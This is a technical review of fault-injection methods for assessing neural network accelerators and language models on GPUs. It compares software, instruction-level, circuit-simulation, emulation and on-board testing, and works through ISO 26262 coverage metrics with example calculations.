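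One stuck bit can corrupt many values during a run, so comparing it with one flipped weight would be unfair. For each stuck bit, the team counted how often the bit should have had the opposite value, and divided this by the number of times the program used the register. It then flipped bits in the weights or activations at rates from the same range. The table gives the accuracy at the higher of the two rates, up to one wrong bit in 100,000:

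| Network | Injected fault | No protection | Ranger | Swap ReLU6 | Adaptive Clipper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5 | flipped bits in weights | 75.5% | 93.5% | 76.4% | 95.0% |
| LeNet5 | flipped bits in activations | 75.1% | 93.6% | 88.1% | 94.0% |
| LeNet5 | stuck bit at an arithmetic unit | 86.2% | 91.4% | 90.5% | 91.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | flipped bits in weights | 66.6% | 69.4% | 81.6% | 72.5% |
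| MobileNetV2 | flipped bits in activations | 67.4% | 68.1% | 58.7% | 51.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | stuck bit at an arithmetic unit | 34.3% | 68.5% | 60.6% | 49.1% |
| ResNet18 | flipped bits in weights | 30.7% | 43.9% | 30.6% | 41.3% |
| ResNet18 | flipped bits in activations | 74.0% | 80.4% | 71.0% | 76.0% |
| ResNet18 | stuck bit at an arithmetic unit | 67.3% | 42.5% | 71.7% | 50.4% |

The ranking of the options changed most clearly for ResNet18. With flipped bits in weights or activations, Ranger came first, followed by Adaptive Clipper, no protection and Swap ReLU6. With a stuck bit at an arithmetic unit, the order was reversed, and Ranger's accuracy was almost 25 percentage points below the unprotected network's. An engineer relying on the application-level tests would have chosen the worst of the four options for these faults.

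Esposito and colleagues overstate their results when they say that instruction-level injection "changes completely" the ranking of the protection techniques. On LeNet5, the three techniques rank in the same order in all three tests. On MobileNetV2, stuck bits move Ranger ahead of Swap ReLU6, but so do flipped activations, so some of the disagreement is between two kinds of application-level test. On ResNet18, Ranger ranks first with all of these faults at the lower error rate.

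The ranking also depends on the measure. For stuck bits at arithmetic units in MobileNetV2, Adaptive Clipper achieved the largest reduction in the share of faults that changed the network's answer, 29 percentage points, but Ranger kept the highest accuracy. With altered weights, Swap ReLU6 reduced that share the most. The paper's conclusion reverses Adaptive Clipper and Swap ReLU6, which contradicts its results. Swap ReLU6 also lowers ResNet18's fault-free accuracy from 88.1% to 72.8%.

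The team attributes the differences to how each network uses the hardware, which application-level injection does not account for. Even with the same number of wrong bits, the errors differ. Random flips are scattered over many values and bit positions, whereas a stuck bit repeatedly affects the same position in the same thread. A stuck bit can also corrupt an address, which clamping activations cannot repair. Register faults crashed MobileNetV2 in up to 47.5% of cases, while application-level injection caused no crashes.

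Another likely cause is that the protections also run on the faulty GPU. Adding a protection changes the program, which may change the registers and arithmetic units it uses. In ResNet18, Swap ReLU6 and Adaptive Clipper raised the share of crashes by 10 and 11 percentage points, respectively. The experiment did not separate this effect from the others.

Application-level injection can also make a network look less safe than it is. Jia and colleagues found this for transient faults in tensor cores. They injected between 10 and 1,000 faults per selected part of the run into three image classifiers and an object detector. Changing a layer's finished output in PyTorch generally did more damage than changing the same number of tensor core results by the same factor. To match the damage from 500 application-level errors, they typically needed 20 to 200 times as many instruction-level errors, and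 often had to make each one larger.

One reason is that the hardware builds up each output from partial results, so an error in one of them may affect only part of the final sum. Another is that between 8% and 15% of the tensor core results were zero, and flipping the top exponent bit of a zero gives only 2 rather than an enormous number.

The two experiments do not contradict each other, because Jia and colleagues corrupted only the results of matrix multiplication, where an error cannot directly change an address. Esposito and colleagues also found that flipped weights harmed the unprotected LeNet5 and ResNet18 more than stuck bits at arithmetic units did, but harmed MobileNetV2 less. No single correction factor can therefore convert application-level results into instruction-level ones.

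### Two studies of language models

In their GPU experiments, Chai and colleagues studied language models at the instruction level. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) studied them at the application level with LLMFI, a tool that changes weights and activations in PyTorch. Both teams used NVIDIA A100 GPUs.

| | Chai and colleagues | Huang, Di and Li |
|---|---|---|
| Models | two sizes each of GPT2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, from 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters | Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 7B, from 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters |
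| Tasks | six, including word prediction, summarising and school mathematics | 13, covering reasoning, other languages, mathematics and programming |
| Injected fault | flipped bit in a register that an instruction reads | flipped bit in an activation or a weight |
| Faults per run | one to eight | one in the main experiments |
| What counts as failure | a crash, or any change in the output text | a wrong answer to the task |
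| Main result | 21.7% of runs failed with one fault, 85.6% with eight | accuracy fell by up to about 5 percentage points |

The jump from 21.7% to 85.6% is about what independent faults would produce. A run would survive eight faults with probability $(1 - 0.217)^8$, or about 14%, so about 86% of runs would fail.

Most of the failures were crashes. In a separate experiment with 3,000 single-fault runs per model, Chai and colleagues found 200 silent corruptions, about 1% of the runs. Wrong numbers caused 89% of these and wrong addresses 11%. Over 90% of the crashes came from identifiable errors, such as an out-of-range address or register number. Faults in integer instructions mainly led to crashes, while faults in floating-point instructions caused 59% of the silent corruptions. Error-correcting codes and limits on activations would therefore address different parts of the problem.

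Flipping even the lowest bit of a register crashed the program in 26.4% of runs, compared with an average of about 17% for the lower bits as a group. The paper doesn't explain this. A possible reason is that many GPU instructions accept only addresses that are multiples of 2, 4 or more, and flipping the lowest bit of such an address makes it odd and therefore invalid.

Huang, Di and Li looked more closely at when the fault occurs. A language model first processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results for each token in a memory area called the key-value cache. It then generates the answer one token at a time, and consults the cache at every step. LLMFI divides this into three stages: filling the cache, processing the last prompt token to produce the first token of the answer, and generating the rest. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the three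 models:

| Task | Stage with the fault | Flipped activation | Flipped weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | filling the cache | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | first token | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | later tokens | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | filling the cache | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | first token | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | later tokens | 0.8 | 1.0 |
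| Programming (HumanEval) | filling the cache | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | first token | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | later tokens | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The zeros for BoolQ result from the scoring, because the first token already contains the answer. In the longer tasks, a flipped weight usually does more harm than a flipped activation, since the weight stays wrong for the rest of the run. In one mathematics problem, faults at most of the tested steps had almost no effect, but faults at two steps lowered accuracy by up to 10%. The team suggests that the tokens at those two steps carried important content, such as a number that the model needed later.

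These figures give the effect of a fault that has already hit a particular stage, but faults are more likely to hit some stages than others. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, processing the last token takes roughly a thousandth of the arithmetic. For yes-or-no questions, a random activation fault during prompt processing would therefore cause a loss of about 0.9 points, and the 4.2-point loss would occur only rarely.

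The first token is still worth protecting because checking it adds little delay. Huang, Di and Li had the model generate it twice from the same cache and compared the results. This caught 82% of the harmful activation faults during prompt processing and increased the waiting time for the first token by 3.4%. The check can miss a fault that corrupts the cache, since both attempts read the same wrong data. For the same reason, it would be a poor test for a wrong weight or a permanent fault.

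The studies agree most clearly that flipping the top exponent bit is especially harmful. When Chai and colleagues flipped it in a 32-bit register, silent corruption occurred in 23% of runs for GPT2 and 24% for Llama 3.2, compared with under 1% for the low-order bits. Huang, Di and Li found the same weakness in 16-bit numbers. On BoolQ, flips in that bit reduced Phi's accuracy to 62.8%, while flips in any other position left it above 80%. Image classifiers have the same weakness.

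Both studies also found that the end of the network is sensitive, probably because few calculations remain to absorb an error. In the instruction-level tests, the most vulnerable component was the output layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into scores for each possible token. In the LLMFI tests, it was the last three or four blocks of layers, though the difference was often only a point or two of accuracy. The results for early layers differ. Huang, Di and Li found that models largely recovered from errors there, but in the larger Llama model, errors in the first layer led to a wrong output nearly 30% of the time.

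The overall failure rates cannot be compared because the first study counts a run as a failure if it crashes or changes one harmless word, whereas LLMFI causes no comparable crashes and does not count a changed word as a failure if the answer is still right. Chai and colleagues also give no separate results for prompt processing and token generation, so nobody can use their data to check the effect of timing. Their comparison between tasks is weak because they tested single samples instead of whole datasets. For example, GPT2's success rate on a passage from Wikipedia fell from 68.6% with one fault to under 10% with eight, but another passage might have given a different result.

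### The hidden part of the circuit

An instruction-level tool can only change what a program can access directly, such as registers, memory, and the inputs and outputs of operations. It cannot directly change most of the circuit, including the schedulers that choose which warp runs next, the decoder that interprets instructions, and the latches that hold intermediate results inside an arithmetic unit.

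Many faults in these hidden parts never reach a register. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* acknowledges that injecting directly into destination registers leaves out this earlier masking. The full chance of a failure is

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{fault}) = P(\text{visible error} \mid \text{fault}) \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{visible error})$$

and instruction-level injection measures only the last factor. If one fault in ten inside an arithmetic unit produced a wrong register value, and 21.7% of wrong values caused a failure, only about 2% of the original faults would do so. The one in ten is an invented figure, and an instruction-level tool has no means of finding the real one.

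Jia and colleagues assume that error-correcting codes protect the A100's registers but not its calculations. On a GPU protected this way, flipping a register bit in an experiment reasonably simulates an error during a calculation, but it would overstate the danger from particles that strike stored values, because the hardware would correct those errors.

A hidden fault can also do more damage than a single flipped bit. A scheduler serves many threads, so one fault there may corrupt them all. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an extension of NVBitFI that replaces a result in all 32 threads of a warp with zeros or random values. The tool can reproduce this pattern, but the tester must first know that it occurs. *Understanding the Effects of Permanent Faults in GPU's Parallelism Management and Control* (2023) gets its patterns from a simulation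 of the GPU's logic gates. It records how each gate-level fault changes the instructions, then uses instruction-level injection to reproduce those changes in complete programs on a real GPU.

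## Simulating and emulating faults in the accelerator circuit

Engineers inject faults into a model of the circuit to reach the schedulers, latches and control signals that no program can change directly. They usually use a register-transfer model, which describes what each register holds in every clock cycle and how the logic between the registers calculates the next values. Chip designers write this model long before a factory makes the chip, so they can still change the design in response to the results. Engineers can also use the model to measure how many faults disappear inside the circuit, which they cannot do with instruction-level tools.

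### Injecting a fault into the model

A simulator runs the model one clock cycle at a time. Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025) tested an accelerator with 8-bit weights this way in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*. They loaded a network into the simulated memories and processed an image without a fault as the golden run. In each later run on that image, they used the simulator's "force" command to change the bit in a random flip-flop (a circuit that stores one bit) at a random cycle, then compared the network's output with the golden run's.

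A flipped bit in a register stays wrong until the circuit next writes to that register. A particle can also disturb the logic between registers, which matters only if a register captures the wrong value. In *Not All Faults Are Equal*, Cai, Kiamarzi and colleagues (2026) simulated both kinds of fault in a vector processor and found that flips in stored bits did most of their damage in the data memory, while disturbances in the logic did most in the units that execute vector instructions. A design that protects only its memory would therefore remain exposed to disturbances in the logic.

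In *On the Resilience of RTL NN Accelerators*, Salami, Unsal and Cristal (2018) injected faults into the registers of a register-transfer-level (RTL) model of an accelerator that classified handwritten digits. Permanent faults did more harm than transient ones. Bits stuck at 1 did more harm than bits stuck at 0, because the registers held on average 6.5 times as many zeros as ones. Registers that held intermediate sums were the most vulnerable.

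Their results also help explain why studies disagree about which layers are most sensitive. Permanent faults did more damage in the early layers, while transient faults did more in the late ones. The first layer of that network takes more than half of the clock cycles and the last takes less than 0.1%, so a permanent fault corrupts far more calculations in the first. A transient fault lasts one cycle in any layer, but in a late layer the resulting error passes through fewer activation functions that might suppress it.

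### One faulty unit in a systolic array

Many accelerators use a systolic array, a grid of multiply-accumulate units that pass numbers to their neighbours every cycle. *Monitor Placement for Fault Localization in Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (2023) describes a version in which each unit keeps one weight in place while inputs move from left to right and partial sums move down the columns. Once all the inputs that need these weights have passed through, the array loads the next set.

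Consider an array of 128 by 128 units and a layer with 512 output channels, each with 56 × 56 = 3,136 positions. Suppose each output value is the sum of 2,304 products, as in a 3 × 3 filter over 256 input channels. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Each column works on one output channel at a time, so the array handles 128 channels at once and needs four rounds for all 512.
2. A column has 128 units and adds 128 products per pass. It takes 18 passes to add all 2,304, and an accumulator below the column keeps the running total.
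3. The array therefore loads 4 × 18 = 72 sets of weights. For each set, it processes all 3,136 positions.

The damage from a fault in one unit depends on how long the fault lasts:

| Fault | Duration | Output values it can corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong partial sum | one cycle | 1 |
| Flipped bit in the stored weight | until the next set of weights | up to 3,136, in one channel |
| Stuck bit in the partial sum | every inference | up to 12,544, in four channels |

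If the stuck bit is in column 5, it affects channels 5, 133, 261 and 389. Those four channels contain 4 × 3,136 = 12,544 values, or 0.8% of the layer's output, and each value passes through the faulty unit 18 times. Fewer values may be wrong, because some sums will already match the stuck value. The same unit also works on the other layers, so the fault affects them too.

A PyTorch tool that changes one random activation imitates the one-cycle error well, but not the stuck bit. However, the errors from a stuck bit follow a regular pattern. Agarwal, Chan and colleagues (2023) injected stuck-at faults into a register-transfer model of a systolic array and sorted the resulting output errors into well-defined spatial classes.

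That regularity lets researchers calculate the pattern without simulating the circuit. *DLAFI* (Sadati, Chan and colleagues, 2025) models how the scheduler assigns work to the units and then injects the matching errors in software, three orders of magnitude faster than hardware simulation. The paper found that larger arrays reduce the impact of a permanent fault. The example above is consistent with this, since each column of a 256 by 256 array would handle two of the 512 channels instead of four.

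### Why full simulation is slow

A chip updates all its registers at once, but a simulator has to calculate the updates in software. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulating one clock cycle of a 64 by 64 array took about 100 microseconds. A real array running at 1 GHz would take a nanosecond, so the simulation is about 100,000 times slower. Simulating a whole chip, including the processor core, memories and connections, took 1 hour and 16 minutes for the first layer of ResNet-50, even with a small 8 by 8 array.

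The number of possible faults makes this worse. *Thales* (2022) reports an exhaustive test that flipped every bit of every flip-flop in every cycle of one small 7 × 7 convolution. It took 2.629 billion simulations and 216,000 CPU hours, or almost 25 years on a single processor. Experimenters normally test a random sample instead, using the same formula as for software injection, but they still have to repeat each fault on many images. *A Fault Injection Framework for AI Hardware Accelerators* (Pappalardo, Ruospo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of testing 1,000 faults on 10,000 images each, which would take about 116 days at one second per simulation.

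### Simulating only the affected part

Nearly all of that effort goes into calculations that the fault does not touch directly. Mixed methods simulate the circuit only where the fault occurs and leave everything else to ordinary software. In the tool by Tonetto and colleagues, a run has four steps:

1. PyTorch runs the network up to the chosen layer.
2. The tool cuts out one tile, meaning a block of inputs and a block of weights small enough for the array to multiply in one go.
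3. A register-transfer simulation of the array multiplies the two blocks, with a fault in one unit.
4. The tool copies the result back into the layer's output, and PyTorch calculates the remaining layers.

The tool simulates the array without the rest of the chip. Each unit in the array copies numbers from its neighbour, and the tool can inject a fault by altering a number just before it is copied, so it doesn't need to add injection code to the circuit model. An older tool, HDFIT, adds code to every assignment in the model. Both tools gave identical wrong results for the same faults, but HDFIT took about twice as long.

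*SiFI-AI* (Hoefer, Kempf and colleagues, 2023) had already combined PyTorch with a simulated tile. Pappalardo and colleagues simulated one channel of a layer at a time. They tested 15,000 faults on 100 images in about three days, partly by running simulations in parallel, and estimated that a traditional workflow would have taken about 35 days.

Omland, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *API-Based Hardware Fault Simulation for DNN Accelerators*, do without a circuit simulation for faults in the small memories beside the array. They let the computer multiply the matrices normally and then correct the result to include the fault. If a fault changes a block of weights from $B$ to $B'$, the block of outputs $C$ that depends on it becomes

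$$C' = C - AB + AB'$$

where $A$ is the matching block of inputs. Only the two small products need extra work. The team ran hundreds of thousands of fault simulations on ResNet-50 within hours on an ordinary processor.

Mixed methods work best for transient faults, which usually affect one tile. A permanent fault affects every tile that the faulty unit handles, so the tool would have to simulate all those tiles. Pappalardo and colleagues held a bit at 0 or 1, but only while the array processed one channel of the first layer. They acknowledge that this amounts to a transient fault unless the array processes nothing else.

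Chips with several arrays are harder to simulate because the result also depends on which array gets which piece of work. Omland and colleagues consider a chip with 16 arrays and a program that needs four of them for each of ten multiplications. The arrays can be assigned in 43,680 ways for one multiplication and in about $10^{46}$ ways for all ten. The team suggests simulating a best case and a worst case, which gives only a range for the failure probability.

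### What the circuit models found

The results below come from image classifiers. The figures for Hoefer and colleagues' paper come from a review by two chip-design specialists on SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site.

| Study | Circuit | Faults that changed the predicted class | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonetto and colleagues | 8 × 8 array | 0.55% on average, ten networks | 6% slower than software injection |
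| Hoefer and colleagues | 16 × 16 array | 2% to 8% in the first ten layers, two networks | 7 times as fast as an earlier mixed method |
| Jonckers and colleagues | arrays from 2 × 2 upwards | up to about 30% in the most sensitive register, three small networks | full simulation of the accelerator |

These rates are not comparable because they cover different registers, layers and networks. According to the review, Hoefer and colleagues also chose injection conditions to avoid faults that the circuit would mask, which would raise their rate.

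Tonetto and colleagues also report an average speed-up of 569 times over simulating the whole chip, for one layer of ResNet-50 across five array sizes. The speed-up fell from 1,156 times for a 4 by 4 array to 199 times for a 64 by 64 array, because a larger array makes up more of the chip. It would probably be even smaller for a 128 by 128 array.

Tonetto and colleagues compared faults in the simulated array with faults injected in software into the same networks, almost 42 million in total. The software faults, injected into the numbers in PyTorch, changed the predicted class in 2.98% of cases, more than five times the rate for faults in the array. The circuit masked many of the array faults before they reached the layer's output.

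The ratio was 1.6 for GoogLeNet and almost 11 for DeiT-T, a small vision transformer, so dividing every software result by five would not correct the difference. DeiT-T looked the most vulnerable of the ten networks under software injection, but MobileNetV2 was the most vulnerable in the circuit model. A team choosing between these two from the software results alone could pick the more vulnerable one, at least for this array.

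The effect of a fault depends strongly on the width of the register it hits. The accelerator that Jonckers and colleagues tested stores weights and activations as 8-bit integers but adds up their products in 32-bit registers. Faults in the 8-bit registers rarely changed the predicted class, while faults in the 32-bit accumulators changed it in up to about 25% of cases for a simple three-layer network.

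After the addition, the circuit scales the sum down, rounds it and clips it to 8 bits. Suppose it divides the sum by 256. Flipping the accumulator bit worth 32 then changes the result by only 0.125, which rounding usually removes. Flipping the bit worth 1,048,576 changes it by 4,096, and clipping sets the result to 127 or −128. Even a jump to the end of the 8-bit range can make a small network produce a wrong output.

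With LeNet, the highest rate fell to about 2.5% for handwritten digits but rose to 30% for the colour photographs in CIFAR-10. Jonckers and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the network's lower accuracy on the photographs, 70.8% compared with 98.6%, because a smaller error can change the answer of a less certain network. That is plausible, but the images and the network's input layer also changed, so the experiment cannot separate the causes. Training the same network on the same images to several levels of accuracy would be a better test.

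Control signals are a small part of the array, but faults in them can do disproportionate damage. In the array that Tonetto and colleagues tested, the sums stay in place while inputs and weights move. One control signal indicates that new data has reached a unit, and if a fault switches it off for a cycle, the unit leaves one product out of its sum. Another makes the unit replace its sum with the one from the unit above. If a fault switches that signal on during the calculation, the unit loses its own sum and passes the wrong signal down the column. Faults near the top do the most harm because more units lie below them. Engineers who can protect only some of the units would benefit more from protecting the upper rows, which they could not learn from a PyTorch tool.

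Whether a driving system needs hardware protection depends on how often faults occur and on the failure rate allowed for the whole system, as well as on the 2% to 8% error rate. One of the reviewers on SemiWiki concluded from the error rate alone, which is not enough evidence, that such a system needs protection such as triple voting, in which the majority result of three copies of a circuit is used.

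### Faults that stop the accelerator

A mixed method that simulates one tile always gets a result back, so it cannot reveal a fault that makes the chip hang. To look for such faults, Sotiropoulos, Neu and colleagues simulated a complete accelerator in *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026). The accelerator runs on an FPGA at Belle II, a particle physics experiment, and helps decide within 4.4 microseconds which collisions to record. Radiation from the collisions can flip bits in the accelerator.

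The model has 211,245 signals. Testing every signal with one fault per run would have taken about 488 days, even in parallel, so the team injected dozens of faults into each run, at random times. This made it hard to tell which fault caused a failure, so the team repeated the experiment with faults in only one part of the design at a time.

The measured mean time to failure depended on how failures were detected. It was 110 microseconds with the existing checks, which were a watchdog inside the neural network block and a check on the format of the final output. The team then checked the data passing between the stages, which normally moves every 125 nanoseconds, and counted any gap longer than 2 microseconds as a failure. The mean time fell to 44 microseconds because these checks detected blockages much sooner.

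These times are useful only for comparison, because the simulated fault rate was several orders of magnitude higher than the real one. A difference of 66 microseconds matters for a trigger with a 4.4-microsecond deadline but would hardly matter in a braking system that has tenths of a second to react. In any design, the difference helps engineers find the stage that failed first.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues did not count wrong numbers in correctly formatted output. In the vector processor that Cai and colleagues tested, at least 86% of the observed errors were wrong data, and the rest were control errors that could stop the program. Cai's group checked signals at the edges of the circuit's modules, so they counted a wrong value even if a network would still have given the right answer. The two studies suggest testing for both hangs and wrong answers, but they do not give a general ratio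 of one to the other.

### Emulation

An emulator speeds up the work by running the circuit model in hardware. It is a large machine with reprogrammable circuits that are configured to match the design, so many parts of the model run at the same time. An FPGA can do the same for a small design. In *Pre-Silicon Verification of Software Safety Mechanisms*, by Nabil, Saied and colleagues, the small version of NVDLA, an open accelerator design from NVIDIA, filled 35% of an FPGA but only 0.12% of the emulator. The emulator also gives access to internal signals without changes to the design.

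NVDLA needs a processor to run its driver and start each inference. Nabil and colleagues ran this processor as a virtual machine on an ordinary computer and connected it to the accelerator on the emulator. An inference ran 10 times as fast as when the whole system ran on the emulator, and 1,000 times as fast as in a simulation. This setup lets engineers test safety software together with the accelerator before the chip exists.

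For each run, the team reset the accelerator, injected one or more faults, ran a ResNet18 image classifier and compared the results with the golden run. The paper reports an accuracy loss of about 10% with one fault and 95% with 32 simultaneous faults. It also calls the 10% a detection rate, which seems the better description, because random guessing among the dataset's ten classes would be right about 10% of the time and a network that lost 95% of its accuracy would do worse than that.

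If each fault has a 10% chance of causing a visible difference, 32 independent faults would cause one with a probability of

$$1 - 0.9^{32} \approx 97\%$$

The result for 32 faults is therefore roughly what we would expect from the result for one fault, so it is only weak evidence that faults make each other worse. The 10% figure also does not apply to a random fault in the chip, because the team chose signals that a safety-analysis tool had identified as critical.

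### From test results to ISO 26262 metrics

ISO 26262 judges hardware by failure rates, so engineers have to convert the outcomes of these tests. Suppose handbook formulas, which use data such as the number of transistors, give a chip a total failure rate of 1,000 FIT. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Fault injection without the safety mechanisms shows that 30% of faults could violate a safety requirement. The dangerous failure rate is 300 FIT, and the other 700 FIT come from safe faults.
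2. Fault injection with the safety mechanisms switched on shows that they detect 90% of the dangerous faults. This share is the diagnostic coverage.
3. The mechanisms miss the remaining 10%, which is 30 FIT.

The single-point fault metric is the share of the total failure rate that is either safe or covered:

$$\text{SPFM} = 1 - \frac{\lambda_{\text{undetected, dangerous}}}{\lambda_{\text{total}}} = 1 - \frac{30}{1{,}000} = 97\%$$

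Likhopoy, Park and colleagues, in *Functional Safety Workflow of Internal IP (NPU) Within Large Automotive IC*, list ISO's targets for each integrity level. The last two columns apply them to the example:

| Level | Target for the metric | Undetected dangerous failures allowed | Diagnostic coverage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL A | none | no limit from this metric | none |
| ASIL B | at least 90% | 100 FIT | 66.7% |
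| ASIL C | at least 97% | 30 FIT | 90% |
| ASIL D | at least 99% | 10 FIT | 96.7% |

The example chip just meets the target for ASIL C but misses the one for ASIL D. Because the metric is a ratio, it does not limit the number of failures. A chip with a total rate of 10,000 FIT could also reach 97% with 300 FIT undetected. Omland and colleagues cite a limit of $10^{-8}$ failures an hour for safety-critical car functions, which is 10 FIT, so even the 30 FIT in the example would be too much.

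The choice of injection method can change which ASIL target an array appears to meet. If an array has 1,000 FIT of transient faults and no protection, and every changed classification counts as dangerous, the average rate that Tonetto and colleagues measured by software injection gives 29.8 dangerous FIT. The metric would then be about 97%, which meets the ASIL C target. The rate from their circuit model gives 5.5 dangerous FIT and a metric over 99.4%, which meets the ASIL D target. Neither calculation covers permanent faults or the rest of the chip.

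Combining mechanisms that detect different faults also increases coverage. Nabil and colleagues tested this on a controller for a simple serial connection. Comparing the returned data with the data sent detected 65.0% of the injected faults, and a timeout detected 44.0%. Together they detected 96.3%, because the comparison mainly detects wrong data and the timeout detects a controller that has stopped.

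### A campaign on an automotive neural processor

Likhopoy and colleagues, from Samsung and Siemens, measured such a metric for a neural processor that helps interpret video inside a larger car chip. The processor had to meet the ASIL B target of 90%. The team added the sampling error of 1.21 percentage points to this target and aimed for 91.21%.

The main safety mechanism in this campaign was a self-test. The processor calculates results for prepared inputs, and a controlling CPU compares a checksum of the results with a stored value. A watchdog timer raises an alarm if the processor hangs. To measure how well the self-test works, the team ran the design on an emulator and injected faults that held bits at 0 or 1, with a sample of about 4,600 faults for each block of the processor. Parity checks and error-correcting codes protect the memories, and the team mostly tested these protections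 separately in simulation.

At first, the self-test detected only 36.7% of the faults in one of the main processing blocks. Many faults had no effect because the test inputs pushed the results to the top or bottom of their range, where small changes are lost. The team chose inputs that kept the results near the middle, for example by making positive and negative products cancel out. It also bypassed lookup tables that were not under test. After four rounds of changes, the self-test detected 90.26% of the faults.

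For another block, the team started with a test from real application software, which detected 38.29% of the faults. Such software uses only some of the processor's functions, but the engineers could not exclude the unused ones from the calculation because a later software version might need them. Seven rounds of changes raised the detection rate to 81.96%.

The team calculated a result for each block and weighted it by the block's share of the failure rate. The right-hand column leaves out faults that the team had classed as harmless, and follows from the published counts:

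| Block | Share of failure rate | Reported result | Detected share of the remaining faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing block 0 | 31.35% | 96.44% | 95.8% |
| Processing block 1 | 31.35% | 96.44% | 95.8% |
| Memory access | 17.9% | 83.92% | 76.0% |
| Processing block 2 | 10.86% | 86.43% | 84.1% |
| Peripheral logic | 6.48% | 81.82% | 72.1% |
| Controller | 2.04% | 63.38% | 12.6% |
| Total | 100% | 91.49% | |

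The total of 91.49% just exceeds the team's 90% target. The paper calls this figure diagnostic coverage, but the formula counts harmless faults as covered, so it is closer to a single-point fault metric. That makes it appropriate to compare with the target, but it overstates how many dangerous faults the self-test detects.

The difference is largest in the controller, where the self-test detected only 241 (12.6%) of the 1,919 faults that the team had not ruled out as harmless. Most of the others had no visible effect in the tests, so some may also be harmless, and the true coverage could be well above 12.6%. The controller hardly affects the total because it accounts for so little of the failure rate. Even if its coverage were zero, the total would be about 90.2%.

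It matters more that the team's reported result counts faults in "dead logic", whose output nothing reads, as covered. Design tools often remove such logic before manufacture, and then these faults can't occur in the finished chip. Leaving them out of the calculation entirely would lower the total to about 89%, just below the ASIL B target.

The team also improved the self-test by studying the faults it had missed. The paper doesn't make clear whether the team measured the final result on the same sample of faults. If so, the figure may be slightly too high, and a fresh random sample would be a fairer test. The result applies only to permanent faults. A periodic self-test can miss a transient fault that corrupts one camera frame, because the wrong value may be gone before the next test starts.

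## Testing the physical target processor

A circuit model usually covers the accelerator or one part of it. The product also contains external memory, a power supply and a processor that runs the driver and operating system, often from suppliers that do not share their circuit models. A test on the finished board includes all these parts and runs at full speed with the software that customers will use. However, the tester can see and change only a small part of what happens inside the chip.

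Researchers use words such as "platform" loosely, so the software in a study may not have run on a physical processor. Of four studies from the Politecnico di Torino, only the first two described here provide evidence about physical hardware. Montemurro (2025), in *Fault Injection Analysis of Automotive Benchmarks using HPC-Based Monitoring*, used a real board with an Arm Cortex-A9 processor, but ran ordinary car software instead of a neural network. Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues (2025), in *On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems*, ran 14 image classifiers on three real boards. Sini, Violante and Tronci (2022), in *A Novel ISO 26262-Compliant Test Bench to Assess the Diagnostic Coverage*, used QEMU, a program that imitates a processor, but their procedure for measuring diagnostic coverage is the clearest of the four. Balaara (2020), in *Robustness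 and Sensitivity Assessment of Deep Neural Networks*, simulated the circuit description of a small multi-core processor.

### A test campaign on the deployed chip

Suppose a pedestrian detector processes 10 frames a second, and the safety analysis finds that wrong results could lead to a hazard 0.5 seconds after a hardware fault. ISO 26262 calls this period the fault tolerant time interval. With these illustrative figures, a campaign has eight steps:

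1. Derive the required reaction from the safety requirement. Detection and reaction must together fit within 0.5 seconds, so the team allows 0.3 seconds to detect the fault and 0.1 seconds to reach a safe state. The safe state is the same as in the frozen-camera test, with pedestrian detection unavailable and the driver warned.
2. Load the product's own binary, with the release versions of the model, runtime and driver, the same clock settings and all safety mechanisms switched on. A debug build may keep values in different registers and run at a different speed.
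3. Record golden runs by replaying the same frames many times, and store the outputs, the time each frame takes and any alarms.
4. Choose locations and times at random, with a separate sample for each group of locations, such as weights, activations, address registers and the accelerator's control registers.
5. Inject one fault per run.
6. Observe the system from a second computer, because the fault may corrupt the chip's own log. The computer records the detections, their timing, every monitor's alarms and the commands that reach the brakes.
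7. Classify each run by whether the fault caused a harmful error, and whether the system reached the safe state in time.
8. Compute the diagnostic coverage.

The golden runs must include the other programs that share the processor, since they affect the timing and the contents of the caches. Montemurro therefore ran several car benchmarks at once under a real-time operating system. The experiments also recorded the processor's performance counters, which count events such as cache misses and mispredicted branches. The Cortex-A9 can count only six of its 168 event types at a time, so Montemurro repeated each fault several times to observe more of them. This only works if the tester can reproduce the fault exactly.

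The choice of bits can change the coverage considerably. Sini and colleagues held bits of the program counter at 0 or 1. Changing a high bit sends the processor to an address outside the program, and changing a very low bit sends it to an address where no instruction can start. The hardware detects both errors by itself. Changing a middle bit can send the processor to a valid but wrong instruction, which is harder to detect. A sample with too many high and low bits will therefore overstate how well the safety mechanisms work.

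The injection method can also disturb the test. A debugger usually stops the processor to change a value, while the camera and any external watchdog keep running, so the pause alone may make the software miss a deadline. To check, the team should include control runs in which the debugger stops and resumes the processor without changing anything. If these runs set off alarms, the team needs a faster way to inject faults before it can draw conclusions about timing.

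Suppose 4,000 injections give these results:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| No harmful error, no alarm | 3,200 |
| No harmful error, but an alarm | 100 |
| Harmful error, safe state in time | 560 |
| Harmful error, safe state too late | 40 |
| Harmful error, no alarm | 100 |

Only the 560 runs that reached the safe state in time count towards the diagnostic coverage:

$$\text{DC} = \frac{560}{560 + 40 + 100} = 80\%$$

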